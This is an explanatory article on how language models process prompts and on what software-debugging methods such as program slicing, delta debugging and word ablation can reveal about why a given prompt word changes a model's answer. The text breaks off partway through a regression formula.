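# Can AI engineers explain what each word of a prompt does?

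## What happens to the words of a prompt inside a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a piece of writing, called the prompt, it calculates which word or fragment of a word should come next, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the engineers who run a model can store every number it produces, but they often cannot say why a particular word in the prompt changed the answer as it did.

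In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and all language models of that design process a prompt in much the same steps.

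### From text to lists of numbers

Separate software, called the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix its vocabulary before they train the model. One common method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, so that common words become one token each and rare ones become several. The tokenizer would probably split the Dallas prompt into ten tokens: "Fact", the colon, "the", "capital", "of", "the", "state", "containing", "Dallas" and "is".

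Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the model receives only those ten integers. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models*, point out that ChatGPT never gets the shapes of the letters that a person sees on screen.

The model looks up each integer in a table to get the token's embedding, a long list of numbers. It learns these numbers during training, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Both copies of "the" have the same embedding. Because word order matters, the model also accounts for each token's position, either by adding position numbers to the embedding or, in many newer models, by adjusting the attention calculation described next.

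### Through the layers

The model then passes the ten lists, one for each position, through a stack of layers. A large model has dozens of layers or more. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a set of neurons processes each position on its own. Both add their results to the list already at that position, so each list is a running total.

To compute attention at the last position, "is", the model multiplies the list of numbers there by a table of trained weights to get a query. It multiplies the list at every position, including "is", by two other tables to get a key and a value for each position. It then multiplies the query by each key entry by entry and adds up the products; a larger sum means a closer match. It converts these sums into shares that add up to 1 and uses the shares as weights to average the values. In symbols, position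 i receives Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value at position j, the shares aᵢⱼ come from qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, and d is the number of entries in the query. A layer runs many such operations in parallel, each with its own tables.

In models that write text this way, attention reaches only backwards. "Capital" is the fourth token and "Dallas" the ninth, so the list at "capital" never contains anything from "Dallas", and the model can combine the two only at "Dallas" or "is". Because the model takes its prediction from the last position, an earlier word can affect the first word of the answer only through what attention carries to "is", directly or through other positions. After the first layer, a position no longer represents only its own word. The list at "Dallas" may also hold information from "capital" and "state", and later layers draw on that mixture, which is one reason the effect of a single word is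 hard to isolate.

Each neuron multiplies every entry in a position's list by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function that typically turns negative totals into zero or something close to it. The result is the neuron's activation at that position. The neuron then adds a pattern to the list in proportion to its activation, and a second set of weights determines that pattern. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The most advanced models have millions.

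According to Lindsey and colleagues, a typical neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps in part because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The researchers needed special tools to find evidence that, for the Dallas prompt, the model takes an internal "Texas" step on the way to "Austin", while also using a shortcut in parallel.

### From scores to the next token

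After the last layer the model multiplies the list at "is" by one more table and obtains a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Austin" gets a score and so does "Sacramento", but so do "banana" and the semicolon. The scores can be positive or negative and of any size. A formula with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that the developer usually chooses. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

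Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with invented scores of 6 for "Austin", 4 for "Houston", 3 for "the" and 1 for "Sacramento". At a temperature of 1, "Austin" would get a probability of about 84% and "Houston" about 11%. Raising the temperature to 2 would flatten the distribution, giving "Austin" about 60% and "Houston" about 22%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would sharpen the distribution, giving "Austin" 98%.

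Only the differences between scores matter in this formula, so a word in the prompt can make an answer more likely just by lowering the scores of other answers. This makes the word's effect harder to explain. If some change to the prompt lowered the score of "Houston" from 4 to 2 and left every other score the same, the probability of "Austin" at temperature 1 would rise from 84% to 93%.

The program then either draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling, or takes the most likely one. Sampling is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the next round starts with eleven tokens instead of ten.

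The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that someone who types the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow, given the statistics of public English text (quoted in Willison, 2023). This is a good description of a model that has only been trained on such text. It is only roughly right for chat models, because their further training rewards some answers over others and so shifts their probabilities away from those of public writing.

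### The part of the prompt that users do not see

The Dallas prompt is unusually bare. When a person types a question into a chat application, the model receives much more than the question. A system prompt usually comes first. It contains the developer's standing instructions on matters such as tone, forbidden topics and the tools the model can use, and it can run to thousands of words. Special formatting tokens mark where the instructions end, where the user's message starts and where the answer should begin.

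The model also keeps no record of the conversation between messages, so the application sends the earlier turns again each time, including the model's own replies. If the model can search the web or open files, the application adds the results as more text. Some applications also add saved notes about the user.

The whole prompt forms one sequence of tokens. Formatting marks have embeddings and go through the same layers as the words. Training makes a model respond differently to text in the system prompt than to text in a web page, but a standard transformer has no separate channel for instructions, and attention can mix information from both sources.

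A user who rewords a question and gets a different answer may be seeing only twenty of the several thousand words in the prompt. The answer may have changed because of how the new wording combined with an instruction the user has never read. The application's developer is better placed to explain the change because they wrote the system prompt, but the company that supplies the model may insert its own text.

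### What engineers know exactly, and what they do not

Engineers who hold a model's weights, the numbers that training has set, know a great deal about it. They know the architecture, because people designed it. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, they can also read out the value of every weight and record the activation of every component as the model processes a given prompt. The magazine likens this to having a perfect map of someone's brain together with an electrode on every neuron. They can even change any of these numbers and watch what happens to the output. (Developers who rent a commercial model over the internet have much less: the text of the answer and, from some suppliers, the probabilities of a few of the likeliest tokens.)

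In principle, an engineer could write out the probability of "Austin" as an exact formula in ten integers and several billion weights. But nobody could tell from the formula why "Austin" was more probable than "Houston", or, without running the calculation again, what would happen if the prompt had "city" in place of "state". Quanta Magazine makes the same point about the recorded numbers, which do not amount to an explanation and are little help in predicting how the model will respond to new prompts. Engineers do not know what most of the numbers mean together.

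The gap comes from the way the weights get their values. Researchers have no idea how to choose good ones in advance, so they start with random numbers and give the model a vast quantity of text with one objective, to predict the next token. For each prediction they compute a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continued with "Austin" and the model had given it 20%, the loss is about 1.6; at 84% it is about 0.17. An algorithm then works out, for every weight w, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way:

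w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. The model makes trillions of such predictions during training, and the adjustments accumulate.

No one sets aside a particular weight for Texas during training. A weight that helps with state capitals may also help with cattle breeds or rhymes if that arrangement lowers the loss, and the loss doesn't reward arrangements that people can read. Programmers usually have a purpose for each line of code they write and could explain it in a comment. Engineers could log every change to every weight during training, but each entry would record only that the change made some piece of text slightly more probable, given the values of all the other weights at that moment.

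### What builders and researchers say about it

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that when a generative AI system summarises a document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses certain words over others. By his account, builders set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine, saying that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works.

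Comparing a language model to a grown plant describes its training better than it describes the trained model. Engineers can read out the state of every part of a model, whereas no gardener can do this for every cell in a tomato plant.

In his essay, Amodei calls for more research into the insides of models, which his company pays for and hopes to profit from. But people at other companies have made similar admissions. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superhuman AI, quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who in 2024 thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The page attributes similar statements to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Collecting such remarks obviously helps the book's case, but the people who made them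 had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

People disagree more about how strange the situation is. Amodei calls it essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary from October 2026, accepts that builders know only that their models work, but disputes that this is new, because people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. That correction seems fair, although it doesn't indicate how long it will take to explain language models.

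Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in the journal *Science* in 2026 that human understanding of AI may fall further behind. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their argument that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can move faster than people can understand them, and that agents communicating with each other may drift away from language people can follow. Horvitz and West also fear that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI. These are forecasts more than measurements. They think people need to understand enough to keep meaningful oversight, not every parameter, and they consider partial understanding useful if it catches risks early. An engineer could meet that standard and still be unable to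 explain the effect of a particular word in a prompt.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire and formerly at OpenAI, was more hopeful in an October 2026 essay described by Hindustan Times. He argued that neural networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination, and offered new interpretations of individual neurons in support. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this would be enough. He cautioned that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning on its own could serve a different purpose in combination with others.

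## What counts as an explanation, and how does ordinary code meet that standard?

Cammarata and Nanda disagree partly about how complete an explanation has to be. An engineer who offers to explain the effect of a word in a prompt might be promising any of four things:

- to show that the word made a difference to the answer;
- to say how large the difference was;
- to give the steps by which the word made the difference;
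- to predict what the word will do in a prompt that nobody has tried yet.

Each is usually harder than the one before, but someone who has used a model for months may predict its answers fairly well without knowing any of the steps. These predictions rely on the new prompt being like the old ones, and a person who knows the steps can more easily notice when it isn't.

Programmers have faced similar demands for decades, because they have to explain why a program crashed or printed the wrong number.

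### When a word is the cause of an answer

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. We can't rerun history without an event to check whether it was a cause, so people can still argue about whether the design of a ballot paper made George W. Bush president. A programmer can check by running the program again with one thing changed. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) calls such a change an intervention, which forces a variable to a chosen value and leaves the mechanisms behind the other variables alone.

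Taken literally, the definition counts far too many things as causes. A program would not have crashed without electricity, or if nobody had started it. Zeller therefore defines the actual cause more narrowly, as the difference between the real run and the closest possible run in which the effect does not occur.

A causal claim about a word in a prompt is likewise a comparison between two runs of the model, the actual run and one in which only that word differs. In the Dallas prompt, the model answers "Austin". If an engineer replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", the answer will presumably change, because Oakland is in California. If she replaces it with "Houston", the answer should stay the same. So "Dallas" caused "Austin" compared with "Oakland" but not compared with "Houston", and her claim that "Dallas" caused the answer is incomplete until she names the replacement word.

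The same comparison gives the size of the effect. Write x for the actual prompt, x′ for the altered one and y for the answer:

effect = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

Suppose "Austin" has a probability of 84% after "Dallas", 1% after "Oakland" and 80% after "Houston". Measured as a difference in natural log probability, the effect of "Dallas" is about 4.4 compared with "Oakland" and about 0.05 compared with "Houston". Comparing probabilities also keeps sampling randomness out of the result.

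The engineer could also delete the word, but that also breaks the grammar, leaving "the state containing is", and moves everything after the deleted word one position forward. Zeller's "closest possible" run is easy to picture when the input is a number in a form, but choosing one for a sentence is partly a matter of judgement.

### A small program with a wrong result

In hand-written code, the programming language defines what every statement does, so an instruction to multiply two numbers has the same effect on line 5 as on line 5,000. The following program reads four fields of an order form and prints three results.

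```
1   price    = read("price")
2   quantity = read("quantity")
3   weight   = read("weight")
4   country  = read("country")
5   goods    = price * quantity
6   postage  = 4 + 2 * weight
7   address  = "Ship to " + country
8   print(goods)
9   print(postage)
10  print(address)
```

A customer orders three items at 20 euros each, but a clerk types 30 into the quantity field by mistake. The program prints 600 euros for the goods instead of 60.

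*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) describes a way to cut a program down to the statements that affect a chosen result. The programmer picks a statement and one or more variables, in this case the variable "goods" at line 8. A slice is any shorter program, made by deleting statements, that still gives those variables the same values at that point for every input on which the original finishes.

To find a slice, she works backwards, keeping a list of the variables that matter. At first the list holds only "goods". Lines 7 and 6 set other variables, so she deletes them. Line 5 sets "goods" from "price" and "quantity", so she keeps it and replaces "goods" on the list with those two names. Lines 4 and 3 set neither, so she deletes them too. Lines 2 and 1 set "quantity" and "price", so they stay. The slice consists of lines 1, 2 and 5. Only the price and the quantity, out of the four lines on the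 order form, could have contributed to the 600.

The programmer can now meet all four demands. If she changes the quantity to 3 and runs the program again, it prints 60, so the quantity made a difference, and that difference is 540 euros. The steps are lines 2, 5 and 8. She can also predict that, at a price of 20, each additional item on any order will add 20 euros, and that no quantity will change the postage. This last kind of guarantee makes a slice especially useful in practice, because it lets her ignore more than half of the program.

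The slice doesn't show which of the two inputs was wrong. A price of 2 would also have given 60, so the programmer has to look at the customer's order to see that the clerk mistyped the quantity. Zeller distinguishes causes, which experiments can establish without doubt, from errors, which are departures from what is correct. He writes that without a formal specification there are "no errors, only surprises", because recognising an error takes a specification to compare the program against.

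A slice must also include statements such as "if the country is France", which set no variable but can decide which later statement runs. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. He considered a program with an arbitrary computation in front of a statement. The smallest slice contains that statement only if the computation eventually finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

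Automatic slicers therefore keep any statement they can't rule out. They record which variables each statement reads and sets, but not what it does with them. Weiser's earlier conference paper, also titled *Program Slicing*, gives the example of a statement that sets x to the value x already has. The slicer keeps this statement even though it changes nothing. *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990) defines a slice as everything that "might affect" the value of a variable. The whole program is always a valid slice of itself, though a useless one.

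### Tools for larger programs

When a program crashes, most programming languages can print a stack trace, a list of the functions in progress at that moment with the line at which each one called the next. The trace gives the programmer a first outline of the steps, but it covers only the last moment of the run, and the mistake may have happened much earlier. Zeller distinguishes the defect in the code, the wrong value it produces in memory, and the visible failure, which may follow only after that value has spread through other parts of the program. In his example from the GNU C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, the program's state at a single moment has 42,991 variables with 44,290 references between them, and a run passes through millions or billions of such states.

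Delta debugging avoids this mass of detail by experimenting on the input. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes an algorithm that shortens an input while checking that the program still fails. It first cuts the input into two pieces and runs the program on each. If one piece causes the failure, the algorithm discards the rest and starts again on that piece. If neither does, it cuts more finely and also tries the input with one piece missing at a time. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

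A shorter failing input may still exist, because the input might still fail with two elements removed together even if it passes with either one removed alone. Checking every combination of n elements would take about 2ⁿ runs. The algorithm takes at most n² + 3n runs, and about 2 log₂ n if a single element causes the failure and every test that includes it fails.

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the same work, reports a case in which the Mozilla web browser crashed when a user printed a certain page. The recording of the session contained 95 user actions, and the page had 896 lines. The algorithm reduced these to three actions and one line in 139 automatic runs, which took 35 minutes on a PC of the time. To trigger the crash, the user had to open the print dialogue, then press and release the mouse button, and the page had to contain a SELECT tag, which produces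 a menu. The original page had several such tags, and the algorithm returned only one of them. Removing just one from the full page would not have prevented the crash, so someone who tried that might have concluded that the tag was harmless. Words in a prompt can duplicate each other's effects in the same way.

Another of Zeller's experiments shows that how much of an input is necessary depends on what counts as "the same output". He fed random characters to a set of Unix programs until they crashed, and then shortened the inputs. For a program called FLEX, 2,121 characters were enough to cause some crash, but the shortest input he found that gave the same stack trace as the original crash had 6,749. He points out that if the program's complete behaviour were compared, all of the original input would be significant except for parts with no effect on the final state. Similarly, an engineer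 may well find that only three or four words of a prompt are necessary for "Austin" to remain the most likely answer, but she should expect nearly all of them to be necessary for every probability to stay exactly the same.

Delta debugging shows that an input made a difference, but the programmer still has to find the faulty code. The Whyline, a debugger by Amy Ko and Brad Myers, explains more of the steps. It records a run of a Java program and lets the programmer click on something in the output and choose a question about it, such as why a line on the screen has a certain colour. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* reports that the tool derives its answers by slicing both the code and the recorded run.

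*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) describes a 500-line painting program whose colour sliders produced the wrong colours. In an earlier study, people took a median of ten minutes to find the fault, mostly by searching the code for the word "color". With the Whyline, a user clicks on a badly coloured stroke, asks why it has that colour, and follows the answer back to the statement that created the colour, where the user can see that the programmer took the blue component from the green slider.

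Ko and Myers also tested the Whyline on 20 master's students in software engineering, who had 30 minutes for each of two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines. Ten students used the Whyline and ten used an ordinary debugger with the same interface. All ten Whyline users found the code behind an unwanted checkbox, compared with three in the other group. Four Whyline users and nobody in the control group solved a subtler fault, which left one of two classes with the same name out of a menu. Ko and Myers caution that the sample was small and that neither group could edit the code, as programmers normally would. They also found that the tool helped people locate a faulty method more than it helped them understand what was wrong with it, which they attribute to the tool having no information about what the program was meant to do.

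### Slicing a language model

A transformer is also a program. Its code may be only a few hundred lines long, and the programming language defines every multiplication in it as exactly as the one on line 5 of the order program. An engineer can therefore slice it, taking the probability of "Austin" as the chosen result and working backwards through the ten tokens of the Dallas prompt.

The probability depends on the list of numbers at the last position, "is". In every layer, attention adds values from all ten positions to that list. The attention weights come from softmax, the same formula that turns scores into probabilities, so every position gets a positive weight, even if its key matches the query poorly. A single layer therefore brings the entire prompt into the slice.

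A more careful slicer might look at the values in the actual run and drop any term that the program multiplied by zero. This would not remove any tokens in exact arithmetic, because softmax weights are always positive, though rounding can turn a tiny weight into zero in practice. Even a token whose value is all zeros still has an effect, because its match adds to the sum that softmax divides by and so reduces the weights of all the other tokens.

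The slice excludes the embeddings of tokens that are not in the prompt, and the last layer's neurons at the nine earlier positions, because no later step uses their results. But the same would be true of any other ten-token prompt, so the engineer learns nothing about why this one led to "Austin". If a chat application adds 5,000 tokens of instructions, the slice contains all 5,000.

Slicing fails here because it records that one number depends on another but not how much. An attention weight of 0.9 and a weight of 0.000001 both count as dependence. Weiser's slicer keeps a statement that sets x to x for much the same reason. The engineer could ignore weights under 1%, but the result would no longer have a slice's guarantee, since thousands of small contributions can add up to a large one.

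Some models have layers with a limited attention window, in which each position can draw on only a fixed number of recent positions. Slices of these models can be shorter than the prompt. If the window covers w positions, including the current one, each layer extends the reach by w − 1 positions, so L such layers cover 1 + L(w − 1). In a toy model with four layers and a window of three, the position "is" could draw on nine tokens. The slice for the Dallas prompt would leave out "Fact", and the engineer could be certain that this word had no influence on "Austin".

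The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 30 layers and a window of 1,000 tokens, the reach is 29,971 tokens, longer than most prompts. Some designs also mix limited-attention layers with full-attention ones, and a single full-attention layer anywhere in the stack puts every token back into the slice.

The other tools differ in how well they work on a language model. A standard transformer runs the same functions in the same order for a question about Texas and a request for a poem, so a stack trace would look the same in both cases. A Whyline for the model would have to give its answers as long lists of unnamed numbers. Delta debugging still works because it needs only an input, a way to rerun the program and a test of the output, so engineers can use it to shorten prompts. For one prompt and one named alternative, they can therefore show that a word made a difference and how large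 it was. To explain that difference in steps a person can follow, they first have to work out what the model's internal numbers represent. They usually have to run the model to find out what the word will do in a new prompt.

### Where hand-written code falls short

The order program is easier to explain than many ordinary programs. Many programs run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time, and the result can depend on which thread reaches a shared value first. Suppose a bank account holds 100 euros and two threads each withdraw 30. If both read the balance before either writes the new one, both will write 70, and the account ends with 70 euros instead of 40. A slice of the final balance contains both withdrawals, but the mistake comes from their timing, which does not appear in the program text. When the programmer runs the program again, the threads may take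 turns and produce the right result.

Zeller argues that causality cannot be proved in such cases without a repeatable run. The usual remedy is to record the order in which the threads ran and replay it. *An introduction to Delta Debugging*, an article on Linux.com, describes how a programmer can then compare an order that causes the fault with one that doesn't, and shorten the difference between them as if it were ordinary input. The article adds that most published tools of this kind were closer to proofs of concept than to everyday tools for developers.

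A program's size causes difficulties even when every run is repeatable. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers, which were small by commercial standards at 500 to 900 statements each. Each slice's statements were scattered through the code, in unbroken runs of about 12 on average. Different slices shared many statements, which he took as a sign of how closely the parts of a compiler depend on each other. In the Whyline experiment, seven out of ten trained programmers using an ordinary debugger failed to find the code for one checkbox in half an hour, although they could read every line.

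The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), arguing that the text of a program cannot contain everything its programmers know about it. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can say what each piece of code corresponds to in the world, why the code is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. Naur considered this knowledge the main product of programming, and the code and its documentation secondary.

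He supports the argument with two cases. In one, a group of programmers was extending another group's compiler, with the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and advice from the original team. Several of their major proposals still ignored facilities described at length in the documentation, and would have added patches that ruined the design. The original team noticed this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

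The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Other groups, who had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

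Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documentation alone. He bases this strong claim on only two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved. The Whyline experiment gives some reason to doubt the strongest form of the claim, since ten people who had never seen a program of 150,000 lines all found the code responsible for a particular piece of its output. They did much worse on the subtler fault, which fits Naur's view better. In a later reappraisal of Naur's paper, Barn and Clark complain that software engineering still concentrates on methods and notations, and argue that the idea of a theory should underpin software design.

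A program that has lost its team resembles a language model in some ways. Engineers can run either one, copy it and read every part of it, yet they may not be able to say why a part is there. The program's original team could once have told them, but nobody ever had a theory, in Naur's sense, of a model's weights, because no programmer chose them. The model's engineers have a theory of its architecture and training code.

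### What remains of the contrast

Hand-written code keeps three advantages, none of them absolute. The first is that its parts have names. The fault in the painting program was obvious once a user reached the right line, because it had "green" where "blue" should have been. Names can be misleading or out of date, but someone chose them to mean something. The "Texas" step that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku had no label, so they had to infer its meaning from its behaviour.

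Someone also stated, or could have stated, what the code was meant to do. That intention may be in a specification, in a comment or, as Naur feared, only in the memory of someone who has left the company. A programmer can use it to judge that 600 is a wrong result and to find the line that departed from the plan. A developer can also write down what a system prompt is supposed to achieve and test the answers against it. When an answer is bad, however, there is no plan for the individual weights to compare them with.

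The most practical advantage is that a change to code can have bounded effects. If the programmer raises the fixed part of the postage on line 6 from 4 to 5 euros, the postage on every order goes up by 1 euro and the price of the goods cannot change. The bounds are looser in large programs, as the overlapping slices of Weiser's compilers indicate, but programmers can often still work out which results a change might affect and test those. A developer who changes one word near the start of a system prompt alters the calculation at every later position and has no list of answers that are certain to stay the same.

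## What do engineers learn by removing words from a prompt?

Nobody can list in advance which answers a change to a prompt will affect, so engineers mostly make the change and look at what happens. The most direct way to do this is ablation, which means removing a word or line from the prompt, running the model again, and comparing the new output with the old. Ablation doesn't require access to the model's weights, so developers who rent a model over the internet can use it too.

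### Running an ablation

An engineer first chooses something to measure. For the Dallas prompt, it could be the probability of "Austin". For a chatbot's answer, which may run to several paragraphs, she needs a score for the finished text, such as its length or whether the code in it passes a test. She runs the model on the original prompt and records the score. Then she removes one word, changes nothing else, runs the model again and subtracts one score from the other. If the program samples its answers, she has to repeat both runs and compare averages, and she needs more repeats if answers to the same prompt vary a lot. She then puts the word back and goes on to the next one.

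Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, applied this procedure to system prompts. One of their examples is "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". They replace "Answer" with an underscore, have the model answer a user's question three times, score the answers, and then do the same for each of the other six words. The importance of word k is

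w(k) = average of |f(answer with the original prompt) − f(answer with word k masked)|

where f is whatever score the engineer has chosen. They tried the number of words, a standard formula for how easy a text is to read, and a measure of how close the answer is to a named topic. A word can rank high on one of these scores and low on another, so calling a word "important" means little until the engineer says what it is important for.

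The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so the result doesn't show whether a word made the answers longer or shorter. They also let random variation count as importance. Hackmann and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, at which two answers to the same prompt will usually differ in length. If they differ by 30 words on average, a word with no effect will get an importance of about 30. An engineer can estimate this baseline by applying the formula to two sets of answers to the original prompt.

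To check the method, Hackmann and colleagues added instructions with an obvious purpose, such as "Give a detailed answer", to various system prompts. They then compared the effect of each whole instruction with the importance of its most important word. When one was higher, the other tended to be higher too, for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, though they thought they had too few results for Llama to be certain.

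### Deleting, masking and replacing a word

Removing words from a prompt tests how the model continues a shorter and often broken text. Companies tend to remove whole lines from a system prompt, which causes less trouble because the remaining lines still make sense.

Masking replaces a word with an underscore to keep its place, but the underscore is also a token and can itself affect the output. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, put a lone underscore at the start of prompts that ended with a simple sum. The underscore slightly lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and had no detectable effect on the smaller Mistral-7B.

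Replacement with a named alternative gives the cleanest comparison, but the result depends on the alternative, as with "Oakland" and "Houston" in place of "Dallas". Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid having to choose. They keep the word's position in the prompt and let every token in the vocabulary take a turn there, giving more weight to the tokens that fit. Their score for a prompt x and a response r is

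A = log p(r | x) − log Σᵥ b(v) p(r | x with v in that position)

where b(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v in that position, considering all the other words of the prompt.

The model's probabilities depend only on earlier words, so Shilpika and colleagues calculate these weights with Bayes' rule. For each candidate, they multiply the model's probability that the candidate follows "Fact: the capital of the state containing" by its probability that the rest of the prompt, here "is", follows the candidate. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products so the weights add up to 1.

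Suppose only "Dallas", "Houston" and "Oakland" could fill the position, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the average probability of "Austin" is 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.50, so the score for "Dallas" is log(0.84 / 0.50), or about 0.5. This score measures the effect of knowing that the city is Dallas, for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt.

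The score can therefore be close to zero for a word that the model uses heavily. In "the capital of the state", the other words make "of" almost certain, so nearly all the weight falls on "of" and the average hardly differs from the actual probability. Deleting "of" might still disrupt the model's calculation, so the two methods can disagree about a word without either being wrong.

A token has a negative score when other tokens in its position would, on average, have made the response more probable. Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score when they gave a small Llama model a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for the launch year. The prompt began with "Passage", which the tokenizer split into "Pass" and "age", and the model's answer was a jumble that contained the right year. The fragment "age" had the negative score, and a strong candidate to replace it was "entence".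 When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model's answer began with "The answer is 1997", though it still commented on grammar afterwards. The nonsense word "Passentence" gave the same improvement.

They concluded that the "Passage" format was rare in the model's training data. This is a guess, since they had no access to that data, and "Passentence" suggests that the fragment mattered more than the word's meaning. Still, the score led them to a useful change that few people would have thought to try.

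The method takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the sum requires 100,000 model runs for each position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven short prompts and eight models, the largest of which had 1.7 billion parameters. They suggest limiting the sum to the most likely tokens to save time. The method also needs the probability of every token in the sum, which suppliers of commercial models rarely provide.

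### When two instructions do the same job

All of these methods can miss a word's effect if another part of the prompt also produces it. Suppose a system prompt contains "Answer in one sentence" and "Be brief", and an engineer measures how often the answer is short. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Instructions in the prompt | Chance of a short answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only "Answer in one sentence" | 0.94 |
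| Only "Be brief" | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

When she removes only "Answer in one sentence", the chance falls from 0.95 to 0.93. When she removes only "Be brief", it falls to 0.94. Removing both lowers it to 0.20, a drop of 0.75, but the two separate drops add up to only 0.03. Testing the instructions one at a time therefore makes both look nearly useless.

If she had started from the prompt with neither instruction, she would have reached the opposite conclusion. Adding only "Answer in one sentence" raises the chance by 0.74, and adding only "Be brief" raises it by 0.73. These increases sum to 1.47, almost twice the 0.75 increase from adding both instructions. Statisticians measure this overlap with an interaction term, which here is 0.95 − 0.94 − 0.93 + 0.20 = −0.72. It would be zero if the effects added up.

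If two instructions in a prompt duplicate each other, delta debugging would discard one and report the other as necessary. The remaining instruction is necessary in the shortened prompt but not in the original, where the discarded one does the same job. The SELECT tags on the page that crashed Mozilla duplicated each other in the same way.

Hackmann and colleagues seem to have found a milder case. When they added "Respond in the form of a long story" to prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the whole instruction usually changed the length of the answers more than masking any one of its words did. They think that "long" and "story" both make the answers longer, so either word can presumably still lengthen them somewhat when the other is masked. The opposite can also happen. Removing either "Never" or "prices" from "Never mention prices" may undo the whole instruction, so each word seems responsible for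 its entire effect.

To be sure of finding every such relationship, an engineer would have to test every subset of the words. A prompt of 20 words has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets. Some scoring methods, such as Shapley values, average a word's effect over a sample of these subsets. Testing only pairs takes fewer runs, because 20 words form 190 pairs, but a system prompt of 5,000 words still has about 12.5 million. Hackmann and colleagues suggest masking whole sections first, then masking paragraphs, sentences and words only in sections where masking changes the output. This saves many runs, but the engineer will never look inside a section if another section does the same job.

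Lauziere and colleagues used prompts small enough to test every combination of their parts. Each prompt ended with "3+2=". Before that, it could include at most one of seven short texts, mostly instructions, and any selection from ten worked sums, five of them right and five wrong. They ran all 8,192 (8 × 2¹⁰) prompts on both models. For each prompt, they divided the probability of "5" as the next token by its probability when the prompt was just "3+2=".

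They then fitted a formula in which every part of the prompt adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

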